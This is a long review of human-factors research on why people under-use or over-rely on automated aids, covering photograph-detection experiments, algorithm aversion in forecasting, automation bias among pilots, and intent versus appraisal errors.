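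Other researchers have found a similar preference in different tasks. Riley reported in 1996 that students favoured manual operation even when it was clearly not the best strategy. *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018) summarises a route-planning experiment by de Vries and colleagues (2003) in which people chose between manual and automatic planning and wagered on each trial. They preferred manual planning when all else was equal.

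People who choose their own score over the machine's are not necessarily prejudiced against machines. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave people screening X-ray images simultaneous advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants showed high disuse of both. Dzindolet and colleagues likewise describe their main result as a bias toward relying on oneself.

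### What feedback changed

If students kept their own score because they misjudged who was better, telling them that the detector was better should reduce disuse. Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce tested this with the same procedure in a 2000 conference paper. They gave students feedback on the detector's superior performance after each trial, at the end of the 200 trials, or both, and the feedback did reduce disuse.

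The 2001 report does not say how much announcing the totals lowered the share of students who kept their own scores. It calls disuse in this line of work "widespread and difficult to improve", which suggests that many students still refused the better score. The 81% figure also suggests this, because even if every student without feedback had kept her own score, the drop could have been at most 19 points.

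It is also unclear which belief the feedback changed. Dzindolet and colleagues expected it to weaken the self-serving bias, but showing a student both error totals also corrects her opinion of the detector. Disuse would fall equally whether she had overrated herself or underrated the detector. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling one group only their own errors and another only the detector's.

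Feedback after each trial gives a student more information than the totals do. Without it, she notices the detector's mistakes mainly when the soldier is in plain view and the detector misses him. When the soldier is well hidden and only the detector finds him, she may well conclude that the detector is wrong. She then counts most of the detector's mistakes but leaves out some of its correct answers on difficult photographs. Telling her the right answer each time corrects this, although it also confirms every mistake the detector makes.

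### The reasons students gave

In one of the experiments, 23% of the participants justified their disuse by writing that they trusted the aid less than themselves. This is the only reason in the 2001 report that is plainly about who was more accurate, the comparison on which perceived utility rests. Most students did not give it, which counts against perceived utility as the whole explanation. But the students wrote their reasons after choosing, so some may have looked for a respectable justification instead of recalling their actual reason.

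Among students whose feedback showed that they and the aid had made about the same number of errors, 71% gave a different justification for keeping their own score, saying that they would not earn more by relying on the aid. They were right, because both choices have the same expected payment when accuracy is equal. Keeping one's own score in this case is not an error and does not count as disuse, so a measure of how often people wrongly refuse an aid must exclude these students.

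Dzindolet and colleagues asked why students in this position kept their own score when it made no difference to the reward. Drawing on work by the psychologist Ellen Langer, they suggested that self-reliance gives people an illusion of control. The suggestion is a little odd for this task, because the students had nothing left to control once they had finished the work and chance would pick the ten trials.

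A simpler explanation is that the students treated their own score as the default. "I would not earn more with the aid" is a reason not to switch, but a student who had started with the aid's score could have given the same reason for keeping it. When the two scores are equal, a very slight preference for one's own work is enough to decide the choice, but refusing a far better aid takes a stronger preference or a mistaken belief.

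Many students also wrote about fairness or a moral obligation to rely on themselves. One felt that earnings should depend on "how well I did or didn't do". Such reasons came from 24 students with a human aid (43.64%) and 9 with an automated aid (16.67%). A difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Judging from the percentages, each group had about 55 students.

Fairness understandably came up more often with a human aid, because a student rewarded for the previous participant's answers profits from another student's work, which at a university resembles copying in an exam. Nobody loses credit when a student uses the detector's answers. Some students may have felt they had to earn the reward themselves, whether the alternative came from a person or a machine, which would explain the remaining 16.67%.

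### Ratings favoured machines and choices favoured human aids

Dzindolet and colleagues found that participants were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though their questionnaire answers favoured the automated aids. Concerns about fairness should have had the opposite effect, making students especially reluctant to use another person's work. Something must have discouraged them from using the machine strongly enough to outweigh both these concerns and its better ratings.

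The researchers explained this with a "perfect automation" schema, and the forecasts show how expecting machines to be faultless could count against the detector. Suppose the detector and the previous participant each make 30 errors in 200 trials. The detector has made about 16 more errors than students expected, and the previous participant about 16 fewer, so students would be disappointed in the detector and pleasantly surprised by the participant even though both performed equally well.

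But disappointment alone does not explain the result. Students who only corrected their expectations would rate both aids at 85% and have no reason to prefer the human. To rate the machine lower, they must give its mistakes too much weight. This could happen if people see a human mistake as a lapse but take a machine's mistake as a sign that the machine doesn't work.

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a later questionnaire that measures high expectations of automation separately from the all-or-none belief that automation works either perfectly or not at all. The two were weakly related, and only the all-or-none belief significantly predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

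A forecast of 14.19 errors is evidence of high expectations, but those expectations did not predict the loss of trust, which is a problem for the original explanation. The forecast also suggests that most students did not strictly hold the all-or-none belief, since they expected the detector to make some mistakes and still be useful. The schema may be right about some people, but the forecasts are weak evidence for its most important part.

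*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments with about 270 to 280 participants each. People judged loan applications, simulated X-ray scans or containers in a chemical plant. They made the final decision after receiving a recommendation from an artificial intelligence, a conventional decision support system or a human. Half of them saw their adviser make an obvious mistake.

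Participants trusted the human more than the machines in all three settings. In the X-ray task, average trust was 82.60 for the human, 65.74 for the AI and 69.57 for the decision support system. An obvious mistake did not reduce trust in the machines more than it reduced trust in the human. Participants also underestimated their adviser's reliability. In the X-ray task, their average estimate was 77%, but the actual figure was 90% or 100%.

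The two sets of experiments may be compatible, because the human aids were so different. Rieger and colleagues described theirs as an expert in the subject, while the Oklahoma students compared a program with an earlier participant. Their forecast of 46.17 errors was for another untrained student, and they might have forecast far fewer for an experienced scout. If so, the supposed bias toward automation partly reflects a low opinion of untrained people. The Berlin experiments also measured trust and agreement with advice, and did not require participants to give up their own score.

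Evidence on forgiveness after a mistake is also mixed. Ross (2008), in *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, ran simulations in which unmanned ground vehicles searched an office building. After an obvious error, participants were less likely to agree with a human teammate than with a robot that had made the same error, which is the opposite of what the perfect automation schema predicts.

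*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still offers the schema as a possible reason why people often underestimate imperfect automation. It may be, but the participants in Berlin also underestimated their human adviser, and in the loan task, whether the adviser was a human or a machine made no difference to perceived reliability. An explanation that applies only to machines can't account for these results.

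Two other findings could help explain the split between ratings and choices without invoking a schema. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports two studies in which an automation failure changed trust considerably more than a success did. There was marginal evidence that a failure hurt trust more when the person had got the task right. With the photographs, students are most likely to notice the detector's failures when their own answer was right. These effects could explain why students came to favour the detector less over 200 trials, although we would need the same measurements for human aids to know whether the effects are stronger for machines.

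The other explanation comes from Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's *The dynamics of trust*, which found that delegation followed trust less closely when people believed their partner was human. A student could therefore rate a human aid below the detector and still be fairly willing to use it. If so, the ratings of human aids were a poor guide to whether students would use them, and there is less of a contradiction to explain.

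### What a fifty-cent loss can show

Keeping one's own score was cheap. With ten trials at 50 cents each, the expected cost is:

expected cost = $5 × (aid's accuracy − own accuracy)

A student who is right 80% of the time can expect $4.00 in coupons if she chooses her own score. She could expect $4.50 with an aid that is right 90% of the time, so choosing her own score loses her 50 cents on average.

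| Own accuracy | Aid's accuracy | Expected from own decisions | Expected from aid's decisions | Cost of keeping one's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | $4.00 | $4.00 | $0.00 |
| 80% | 90% | $4.00 | $4.50 | $0.50 |
| 77% | 93% | $3.85 | $4.65 | $0.80 |
| 50% | 75% | $2.50 | $3.75 | $1.25 |

The third row uses the students' forecasts for the previous participant and the detector. The last row is for a student who guesses every time and has an aid that makes half as many errors. A person whose aid makes half as many errors as she does can expect to lose at most $1.25 under this payment, unless she does worse than chance.

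If a student is 80% accurate, the detector is 90% accurate, and their mistakes are unrelated, she will beat the detector in about 16% of draws of ten trials and tie with it in about another 21%. So nearly four times in ten, she loses nothing by keeping her own score. The detector is still the better bet, but the difference won't matter much to her unless she is quite interested in the cafeteria coupons.

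A student may value having her own work count, because it seems fairer or because she wants to see how she did. She will keep her own score if that value is greater than the expected cost. If she and the aid are equally accurate, any value above zero is enough. If she is 80% accurate and the aid is 90% accurate, the value has to exceed 50 cents. A student who would happily give up 50 cents for this is not making a mistake in any ordinary sense, although her choice is a mistake under the usual definition of disuse, which counts only correct answers or coupons.

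The 81% figure shows that a preference for one's own score is common, but gives little indication of how strong it is. The students might have switched to the machine's score for a dollar, or refused at almost any price. Offering different groups 50 cents, $5 and $50 for each correct decision would help test this. If most of the refusals disappeared as the payment rose, the preference would be real but of little practical importance.

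Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments never varied the consequences, and predict that larger rewards or penalties would have reduced disuse. But there is also a reason to expect the opposite. In their framework, people put in more effort when the outcome matters more, and so rely less on the aid. The researchers suggest that disuse may be the greater problem in combat for this reason, and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned off their automated systems.

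The two predictions are compatible if timing matters. When the work is still ahead, higher stakes give people a reason to try harder, and they may prefer to do it themselves. These students had already finished, so trying harder couldn't change either score, and higher stakes would only increase the loss from choosing the worse one. If timing does matter, even a well-paid version of the coupon choice would not show what a soldier does while still searching. The interviews don't settle the question either, because soldiers may switch off a system that is actually worse than they are.

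The use of student participants adds to the uncertainty. Students are used to marks that depend on their own work, and in some of these experiments the reward was extra credit instead of coupons. They therefore probably appealed to fairness more often than people would in a workplace, where they use tools all day without feeling that they have cheated. Riley also found that students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to use automation, which suggests that a student sample may exaggerate self-reliance.

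A trained scout with years of practice might outperform the detector, and would then be right to keep her own score. She would also have to answer for any soldier she missed, whereas the students risked at most a few dollars in coupons.

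## What changes when people see the aid's answers and mistakes

The students who chose between two scores had given their own answer to every photograph before they saw the contrast detector's. Dzindolet and other researchers also ran the task with the detector's answer first. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), they reported that students then relied on the aid too much rather than too little.

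### The photograph task with the aid's answer first

Ninety-one students looked at 226 photographs of the Fort Sill terrain. Some had no aid, and the others had one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the aid displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one, and the next screen asked whether the student thought a soldier was there. Students could take as long as they liked to answer but couldn't see the photograph again.

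Students erred with a probability of .27 when the aid was wrong, which the researchers called misuse, and .13 when the aid was right, which they called disuse. Misuse was more common than disuse whichever aid the students had.

Dzindolet and colleagues attributed the pattern to automation bias, the use of a machine's answer as a shortcut. In the extreme case, someone accepts the answer at once, but they may also think the problem through and still give the machine's answer too much weight. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) found signs of this milder form among pilots whose computer had proposed a poor flight plan. Many explored other routes less than pilots who had not seen the plan.

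In a flight simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert. They evidently knew the right procedure but did not follow it when the alert appeared.

The photograph task is not ideal for detecting this shortcut. In automation bias, people are supposed to rely on the aid instead of searching for evidence, but the picture had gone by the time students answered, so they had little left to search. They could only weigh their memory of a brief glimpse against the aid's verdict. Someone in that position should give a good aid's verdict considerable weight.

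### Why the two error rates do not prove misuse

Suppose a student copies every answer from an aid that is right 90% of the time. Her error rate is 1.00 when the aid is wrong and 0 when it is right. By the researchers' measure, this is the most extreme misuse possible, but she still gets 90% of the answers right. If she would get only 80% right on her own, copying is the better choice.

A student who ignores the aid will have the same error rate whether the aid is right or wrong, provided its mistakes occur at random. The gap between .27 and .13 therefore suggests that the aid's answers influenced the students. But any influence produces a gap like this, even if it improves their results.

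The two rates also leave out how often the aid was wrong. The table below applies the rates to 100 photographs for each aid. It is only a rough guide because the researchers pooled the rates across the three aids and estimated the error rate using signal detection theory instead of counting wrong answers. The error rate is roughly how often a student comparing an empty photograph with one that contained a soldier would think the empty one was more likely to contain a soldier.

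| Aid's reliability | Student's errors when the aid is wrong | Student's errors when the aid is right | Student's total errors | Errors from copying the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10.8 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 40 |
| 75% | 6.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 10 |

With the best aid, students make about four times as many errors by contradicting a correct answer (disuse) as by going along with a wrong one (misuse), and they would make fewer errors if they always copied the aid. With the worst aid, misuse is more common by count as well as by rate, but students still make fewer than half as many errors as the aid. The same two rates can therefore look like misuse or disuse, depending on whether one compares the rates or counts the mistakes.

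The lack of any effect of reliability is better evidence that students gave the aids' answers the wrong weight. About half the photographs contained a soldier, so an aid that was right 60% of the time was only slightly better than a coin toss. Its answers deserved much less weight than those of an aid that was right 90% of the time. If students weighed both equally, they must have relied too much on the poor aid or too little on the good one. Dzindolet and colleagues point out that students learned how reliable their aid was only early in the session. With feedback after every photograph, they might have treated the aids differently.

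To show harmful over-reliance, researchers need to compare people who have the aid with people who judge the same items without it. Suppose unaided students would be wrong on 20% of the photographs the aid gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. With the 60% aid, the reported rates would then mean 2.8 extra errors per 100 photographs from following bad advice and 4.2 fewer from following good advice, so even this poor aid would help slightly. Researchers also need the unaided group to measure how hard the photographs are. If an aid fails mostly on photographs that people also find difficult, people will make more errors when the aid is wrong, even if they ignore it.

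Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) made this comparison in a simulated flight task and found that participants without an aid did better on a monitoring task than those with a very reliable but imperfect one. Aided participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its recommendations even when other instruments, which were always right, contradicted them. This is much stronger evidence of misuse than the results with the photographs, because the aided participants could have checked the instruments and those without an aid did better.

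Seeing the answer first does not always make people follow it, though. In the Dalhousie soil-sample experiment, the recommendation also came first, but participants' accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% even after the aid became perfect. They therefore rejected correct recommendations on 15% to 20% of samples, although they had no way of knowing that the aid no longer made mistakes.

The evidence that seeing the aid's answer first turns disuse into misuse is also limited. Dzindolet and colleagues call their evidence for automation bias indirect because it compares separate studies. Those studies also measured reliance differently. Students who saw the answer first decided on each photograph, while those who saw it last made a single choice between two complete scores. A convincing test would randomly assign people to see the answer before or after giving their own, and measure reliance the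 same way in both groups.

### Obvious mistakes and running totals

People who see an aid's answers also see some of its mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies of how this affects trust, again with Cameron University students and photographs of Fort Sill. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err.

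A mistake on an easy photograph lowered trust, perhaps because students who noticed it expected the aid to do badly on difficult photographs too. That would be a reasonable expectation of a human helper, since someone who overlooks a soldier standing in the open will probably overlook one in the bushes. But different photographs may be difficult for a program. It could miss a soldier in plain view because of the lighting and still detect a camouflaged one that people rarely notice.

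Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the effect of easy errors more directly in another target-detection task. They compared aids that erred only on difficult trials with aids that made some or all of their errors on easy ones. Participants whose aid made easy errors trusted it less, disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, and performed worse overall. People can correct an easy error themselves, so it does most of its harm later, when they reject the aid's advice on items where they need it.

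In one of the 2003 studies, the researchers hid the aid's individual answers and gave students running feedback on its performance and their own. Students then relied on the aid appropriately, using a better one more than a worse one. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, most students stuck with their own score after learning that the detector was far better. They had seen its answer to each photograph as well as the totals. If the detector's obvious mistakes had put them off, hiding those mistakes should make the totals more persuasive.

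The students may also have had more time to absorb running totals than totals they saw only at the end, so hiding the aid's answers might not explain all of the difference. Hiding the answers is also a remedy only when people must choose between doing the whole task themselves and handing it over, because someone who wants help with a particular photograph has to see the aid's answer for it.

Explaining the mistakes had a different effect. In the 2003 studies, explanations increased trust and reliance for good and bad aids alike. An explanation might be that a program that looks for contrasts can mistake the shading of a tree for a human shape. A student who knows this can treat a false alarm as an expected limitation and keep using the aid. It makes sense that this happened even with bad aids, because the student learns why the aid errs but not how often. An aid that is right 60% of the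 time and one that is right 90% of the time could confuse trees with soldiers for the same reason.

People need information about frequency to tell the two aids apart. Research on alarms offers some support for this. Bliss and colleagues found that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has often been false.

People who know how good an aid is may still use it poorly. In *Decision Support Systems for Route Planning*, participants checked truck allocations that a simulated aid had recommended in four scenarios. The aid's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, and participants received either no explanation of how it worked or one in the form of a short text, a flowchart or annotated tables. They appropriately trusted less accurate aids less, but their checking was significantly worse whenever the aid was imperfect. Some of that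 drop would occur even with ideal trust, because only a flawed plan contains errors that the checker has to find. Participants who reported more experience with path planning and AI algorithms also checked less accurately.

### Errors in manual and automatic route planning

In the photograph experiments, the aid's mistakes were hard to separate from the student's own. The researchers could set the aid's accuracy, but the students' accuracy depended on their eyesight and attention. To deal with this problem, De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) varied the errors in manual and automatic planning separately in their route-planning experiment.

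For this design, the perceived utility account predicts that errors in automatic planning will lower trust and errors in manual planning will lower self-confidence, so errors in either mode should push people towards the other. If both modes are equally bad, the two effects should roughly cancel. But people preferred manual planning when all else was equal. The researchers set the error rates, so a real difference in performance can't explain that preference. People may have taken their own errors less seriously than the machine's, or they may have wanted to plan the route themselves whatever the results.

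People can also form an opinion of a route planner before they see it make any mistakes. De Vries and Midden (2008), in *Effect of indirect information on system trust and control allocation*, studied the effects of hearing other users' evaluations, separating an evaluation's overall tone from a cue about how many people shared a favourable opinion. Most laboratory studies of trust leave out such evaluations, although buyers of navigation systems have often read reviews or talked to other owners first.

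### Betting on a forecasting model

The best-known experiments on how people react to seeing a machine make mistakes come from research on forecasting, which developed separately from the work on automated aids. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave people a choice between a statistical model's forecasts and human ones. They called the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a better algorithm "algorithm aversion", and they suspected that it depends heavily on whether people have seen the algorithm perform.

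In Study 1, 361 people at a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer for a business school. They received eight pieces of information about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates, on a scale of percentiles. The researchers told them that thoughtful analysts had built a model from hundreds of past students using the same information. They then assigned participants at random to one of four conditions:

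- Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off they were.
- Some saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results.
- Some made their own forecasts and saw the model's beside them, with the true results.
- Some went straight to the choice without seeing either perform.

All participants then made ten paid forecasts, each worth $1 if it fell within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten. This resembles the coupon choice, except that participants chose before doing the work.

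In Studies 3a (410 participants) and 3b (1,036 participants), people instead ranked US states by the number of departing airline passengers, using facts such as population rank and the number of major airports. They saw or made at most ten practice forecasts and were paid for one forecast. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and a participant from Study 1, so their own ability was not involved.

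In every study, human forecasters produced more error than the model, by 15% to 29% in forecasts about business students and 90% to 97% in forecasts about airline passengers. Even so, in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 (about 83%) saw the model produce the lower average error.

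The size of the effect varied a good deal across studies. Converting the reported test statistics to correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, allows a rough comparison. Seeing both forecasters, rather than never seeing the model perform, correlated with rejecting the model at about .38 in Study 1, .23 in Study 4, and only .12 and .15 in the airline studies. The effect was smallest where the model's advantage was largest, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

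The evidence is also weaker for participants who personally saw the model do better. In Study 3a, they were not significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. Dietvorst and colleagues had obtained some weaker results in earlier, similar studies, so they repeated Study 3a with about 2.5 times as many participants. In the repeat, Study 3b, the effect was significant for this group too. This makes a chance finding unlikely, but the replication was run by the same researchers and used the same task.

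### How people's beliefs changed

Participants in the experiments also rated their confidence in the model and in the human forecaster from 1 to 5. In Study 1, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen neither set of results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Average confidence in themselves was 2.70 in the first group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own results, a difference too small to rule out chance. Across the studies, lower confidence in the model helped to explain why people who had seen it perform rejected it, while changes in confidence in the human did not.

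Other questions in the same studies show that people also learned from their own mistakes, which counts against reading this as a double standard. In Study 3b, people without practice expected to rank about 17 of the 50 states perfectly, while those who had seen only their own results expected about 8. Expectations of the model fell from about 30 to 15 among people who had seen only the model's results. Both estimates roughly halved, but the estimate for the model fell further in absolute terms because people had expected much more of it, as students had of the contrast detector.

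The estimates below are from people who had seen neither forecaster and people who had seen both. For the business students, the figures are the percentage of forecasts within five percentiles of the truth. The actual percentages are calculated from the average payments. For the airline passengers, the figures are the average error in ranks, so lower is better.

| Task and forecaster | Estimate without practice | Estimate after seeing both | Actual |
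|---|---|---|---|
| Business students, model | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Business students, oneself | 37% | 32% | 14% |
| Airline passengers (3b), model | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Airline passengers (3b), oneself | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Participants in the business-school task greatly overestimated both their own performance and the model's, but after practice they judged the difference about right. They put the model 5 percentage points ahead, and the true difference was 4. In the airline task, practice made people's estimates of the difference less accurate. The model's average error was 4 ranks smaller than their own. People without practice thought it was 3 ranks smaller, while those who had watched both forecasters thought it was only 1.8 ranks smaller.

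On average, people who had seen both the model and the human perform still thought the model was more accurate, so a simple comparison of reliability should have led them to choose it. Yet participants who had seen the model perform usually chose the human forecaster. Averages can hide people who rated themselves higher, and some participants may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice, which they had already made. But the confidence ratings point to the same gap between belief and choice. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. Participants generally chose the model only when they were more confident in it.

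Even among participants in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, seeing it perform reduced the share who chose it from 63% to 55%. This counts against the idea that people reject a model because they hope for a perfect forecast. Still, more than half of this group bet on the model after seeing its errors.

A person could reasonably choose her own forecasts over the model's if she expected to improve in the paid round. Participants did rate human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. But people's accuracy barely changed. In Study 1, their average error was 26.7 percentiles in the practice round, among those who saw both forecasters, and 26.6 in the paid round, among all participants. In Study 3b, it was about 8.3 ranks in both rounds.

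### Limits of algorithm aversion

All participants in Study 2 saw both forecasters, but the researchers varied the payment rules. Some participants earned $1 for every forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, a much easier target than 5. They were less likely to choose the model than people paid under stricter rules. Their confidence in the model was no lower, but they were more confident in themselves, averaging 3.20 against 2.67. So a change in self-confidence does influence the choice, even though seeing their own mistakes had little effect on people's self-confidence in the other studies.

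People were also more likely to choose the model in Study 4, where the alternative was someone else's forecasts, than in Study 1, where it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues caution against comparing separate experiments, but the difference is consistent with people resisting the model partly because they prefer their own work.

The stakes were again small. In Study 1, choosing oneself over the model cost an average of 40 cents over ten forecasts, and in Study 3b it cost about 20 cents on the single paid forecast. The experiments also don't show what people would do if the model were many times more accurate than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues expect that a large enough advantage would overcome the aversion, but they note that algorithms seldom outperform people by more than the models did in these studies.

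People may not always judge machines more harshly than human experts for their mistakes. In Rieger and colleagues' experiments, an obvious mistake did not damage trust in a machine more than trust in a human expert. Their participants received advice but made the final decision themselves, whereas participants in the forecasting studies who chose the model had to give up their own forecasts entirely. People may be more tolerant of an aid's mistakes when they can overrule its advice.

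In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) let participants earn money by relying on either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Participants who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were more willing to use it, even when they could adjust them only slightly. A small adjustment can't correct a large mistake, so these participants probably wanted some say in the forecast as well as a more accurate one.

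## Refusing an aid known to be better

In the forecasting studies, some people thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, yet still bet on themselves. Perceived utility can't explain their choice, because their own comparison favoured the machine. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) proposed a decision model that includes such people in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*. Their model distinguishes three ways someone can end up using a machine too much or too little.

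### Three ways to choose wrongly

A person may not realise that she has a choice, which Beck and colleagues call a recognition error. The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, in Colombia, shows how something like this might happen. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew entered part of the code for a beacon near Cali, and the flight computer listed the beacons that matched. Out of habit, the crew selected the first one, which was at Bogotá, dozens of miles behind them. The computer began turning the aircraft towards Bogotá, and the aircraft soon hit a mountain. The crew may have known that they could navigate another way, but people acting out of habit can make a decision without considering the alternatives.

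Laboratory studies reveal little about how common recognition errors are, because the researchers usually point out the choice to participants.

The model also includes appraisal errors, in which a person misjudges the options, and intent errors, in which she knowingly takes the worse one. The 2002 chapter calls intent errors "action errors". The later name is clearer, because "action error" could also suggest a slip, such as pressing the wrong button.

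Researchers need to know both what the person believed and what she chose to tell appraisal errors from intent errors. The table shows the possibilities when the aid is more accurate than she is.

| Who she thinks is more accurate | Whose answers she uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The aid | The aid's | Appropriate reliance |
| Herself | Her own | Disuse from an appraisal error |
| The aid | Her own | Disuse from an intent error |
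| Herself | The aid's | Appropriate reliance, by luck |

Someone who sees only the choice can't tell the middle two rows apart. In the last row, she might think she is more accurate than the aid but use it because she is tired. Her choice gives the better result even though she misjudged which option was more accurate and then acted against that judgement.

The same distinction applies to misuse. Someone makes an appraisal error if she uses an aid because she wrongly thinks it is better than she is. If she knows it is worse and uses it anyway, perhaps to finish early, she makes an intent error.

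### Why intent errors are a problem for perceived utility

Perceived utility alone cannot explain intent errors, such as knowingly refusing a better aid, because people would always choose whichever option they thought more accurate. The 2001 framework can account for these errors because it treats perceived utility as one influence among several, including effort, rewards and moral obligation. But unless it specifies how strong these other influences are, it can explain any choice after the fact.

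The best-known evidence for intent errors is the 81% of students who kept their own score after learning that the contrast detector had done far better. But a student may still have thought herself the better judge if she suspected that the researchers had rigged the totals or blamed her own total on bad luck. Her refusal would then be an appraisal error.

Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting studies provide better evidence on this point because the researchers recorded participants' beliefs as well as their choices. But a forecaster can be more likely to get an answer exactly right and still be further off on average. Some of the people who bet against a model they thought more likely to be exactly right may have expected its average error to be larger.

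Appraisal errors and intent errors need different remedies, so Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce treated them separately in a 2007 experiment, using performance feedback for appraisal errors and a second intervention for intent errors. If people keep refusing a better aid after hearing the performance totals, the next step is to ask whether they believed the totals, because more feedback will help only if they did not.

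### Competing with the machine

People can refuse a better machine because using it feels like losing to it. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) use the term "John Henry effect" for unwillingness to use automation that comes from competing with it. The name refers to a railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died from the effort.

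The researchers expected the effect to grow with personal investment, meaning how much people had at stake in their own unaided performance. Operators did a target detection task and learned how many errors they and an automated device had made. They could then rely on either the automation or a person's performance, which was their own in the high-investment condition and someone else's in the low-investment condition.

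Operators who could rely on themselves instead of a machine were more likely to turn it down when they should have used it (disuse) than operators whose alternative was another person. They were also less likely to use it when they should not have (misuse).

The two results are more informative together than either would be alone. If people with a personal stake had simply paid less attention to the error totals, their choices would have been more random, and misuse should have risen along with disuse. A general dislike of machines can't explain the difference either, since both groups had a machine as one of their options. The results fit a constant preference for one's own work, which can be written as:

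use one's own answers if: own accuracy + value placed on one's own work > aid's accuracy

Suppose someone values doing a task herself as much as 8 percentage points of accuracy. She will refuse an aid that is 5 points more accurate than she is and accept one that is 15 points more accurate. She will also refuse an aid that is 5 points less accurate, even if she is tired enough to value delegating at 10 points. Without her preference for doing the task herself, she would use that aid. The same preference therefore causes disuse of the slightly better aid and prevents misuse of the worse one.

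Beck and colleagues suggest developing interventions to counter the harmful effects of competition with machines, but an intervention that makes people less attached to their own work may also make them more willing to use a bad aid. As an invented example, suppose that people with no personal stake choose wrongly 20% of the time, whether the aid is better or worse than they are, while people with a stake refuse 40% of better aids but accept only 5% of worse ones. The people with a stake would do worse than the others if nine aids in ten were better than their users (36.5% wrong choices), but would do better if only one in four were (about 14%). An organisation should therefore find out how often its aids beat the people using them before it discourages self-reliance.

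The experiment provides less evidence that competition was the cause. People might prefer their own work because they want to beat the machine, because they think they should earn their own reward, or because they would have kept their own score against any rival. A further test could offer a third group a choice between their own performance and a more accurate person's. If they refuse the person as often as others refuse the machine, the effect has little to do with machines. Merritt and colleagues' X-ray experiment, in which people underused advice from both an automated aid and a supposed human adviser, suggests that this could happen.

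Disbelief is also still possible, because people may excuse their own errors in ways they wouldn't excuse a stranger's. A student who remembers being distracted during a dozen photographs can conclude that her total understates her ability, but she has no such memories about another person. This would be an appraisal error, and it would produce the same pattern of more disuse and less misuse.

### An aid that makes no errors

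Some of this uncertainty disappears if people know the machine is always right, because they can't reasonably expect to do better. Cornelius (2015) studied intent errors with such a machine in *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, using a task that simulated soldiers' decisions about whether to fire. This is a graduate thesis from Appalachian State University rather than a journal article, and Beck supervised it, so it is not independent of the earlier research.

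Cornelius's title refers to a common division of thinking into a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Cornelius randomly assigned participants to work alone or with advice from the error-free machine, and to have 0, 3 or 6 credit points available for correct decisions. Cornelius predicted that people with the machine would answer faster and make fewer errors, and that wrong decisions would take longer than correct ones.

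People with the machine made fewer errors than people without it. Their correct decisions were also faster, but their wrong ones were slower. We would expect this if people usually accepted the advice quickly but sometimes stopped to think and talked themselves out of it. If so, they weren't ignoring the machine through carelessness, and asking them to think harder might not help.

But wrong decisions may also take longer on average with advice because the advice prevents quick errors and leaves slow ones. Suppose that people working alone make ten hasty errors that take one second each and ten errors on difficult scenes that take three seconds each, for an average of two seconds. If the machine's advice prevents all the hasty errors and no others, the average rises to three seconds, although nobody has thought longer about any scene. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations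 by comparing how long people take over the same scenes with and without advice.

Whether the remaining errors were intent errors again depends on what participants believed. Each wrong decision with the machine went against correct advice. If participants accepted that the machine was never wrong, they knowingly chose the worse answer, but if they doubted this, some may have thought its advice was mistaken. Some doubt would be understandable, because few people have used a device that never makes mistakes.

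The number of credit points made no statistically significant difference in any of the analyses. The coupon experiments left open whether people would accept the better score if more depended on it. This result does not support the idea that they would, but it is only weak evidence against it. Six credit points may not have mattered much to the participants, and people who already had perfect advice had few errors left to eliminate. The prize was also for correct decisions in general, so it could have led some people to follow the machine and others to try harder on their own.

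### Other reasons to refuse a better aid

The coupon experiments can rule out the simplest explanation based on enjoyment, that students refused the detector's score because they liked searching the photographs. The work was already over, so refusing the score gave them no more photographs to search. Enjoyment could still matter when the work lies ahead. A person who likes planning routes, for example, might turn off the automatic planner.

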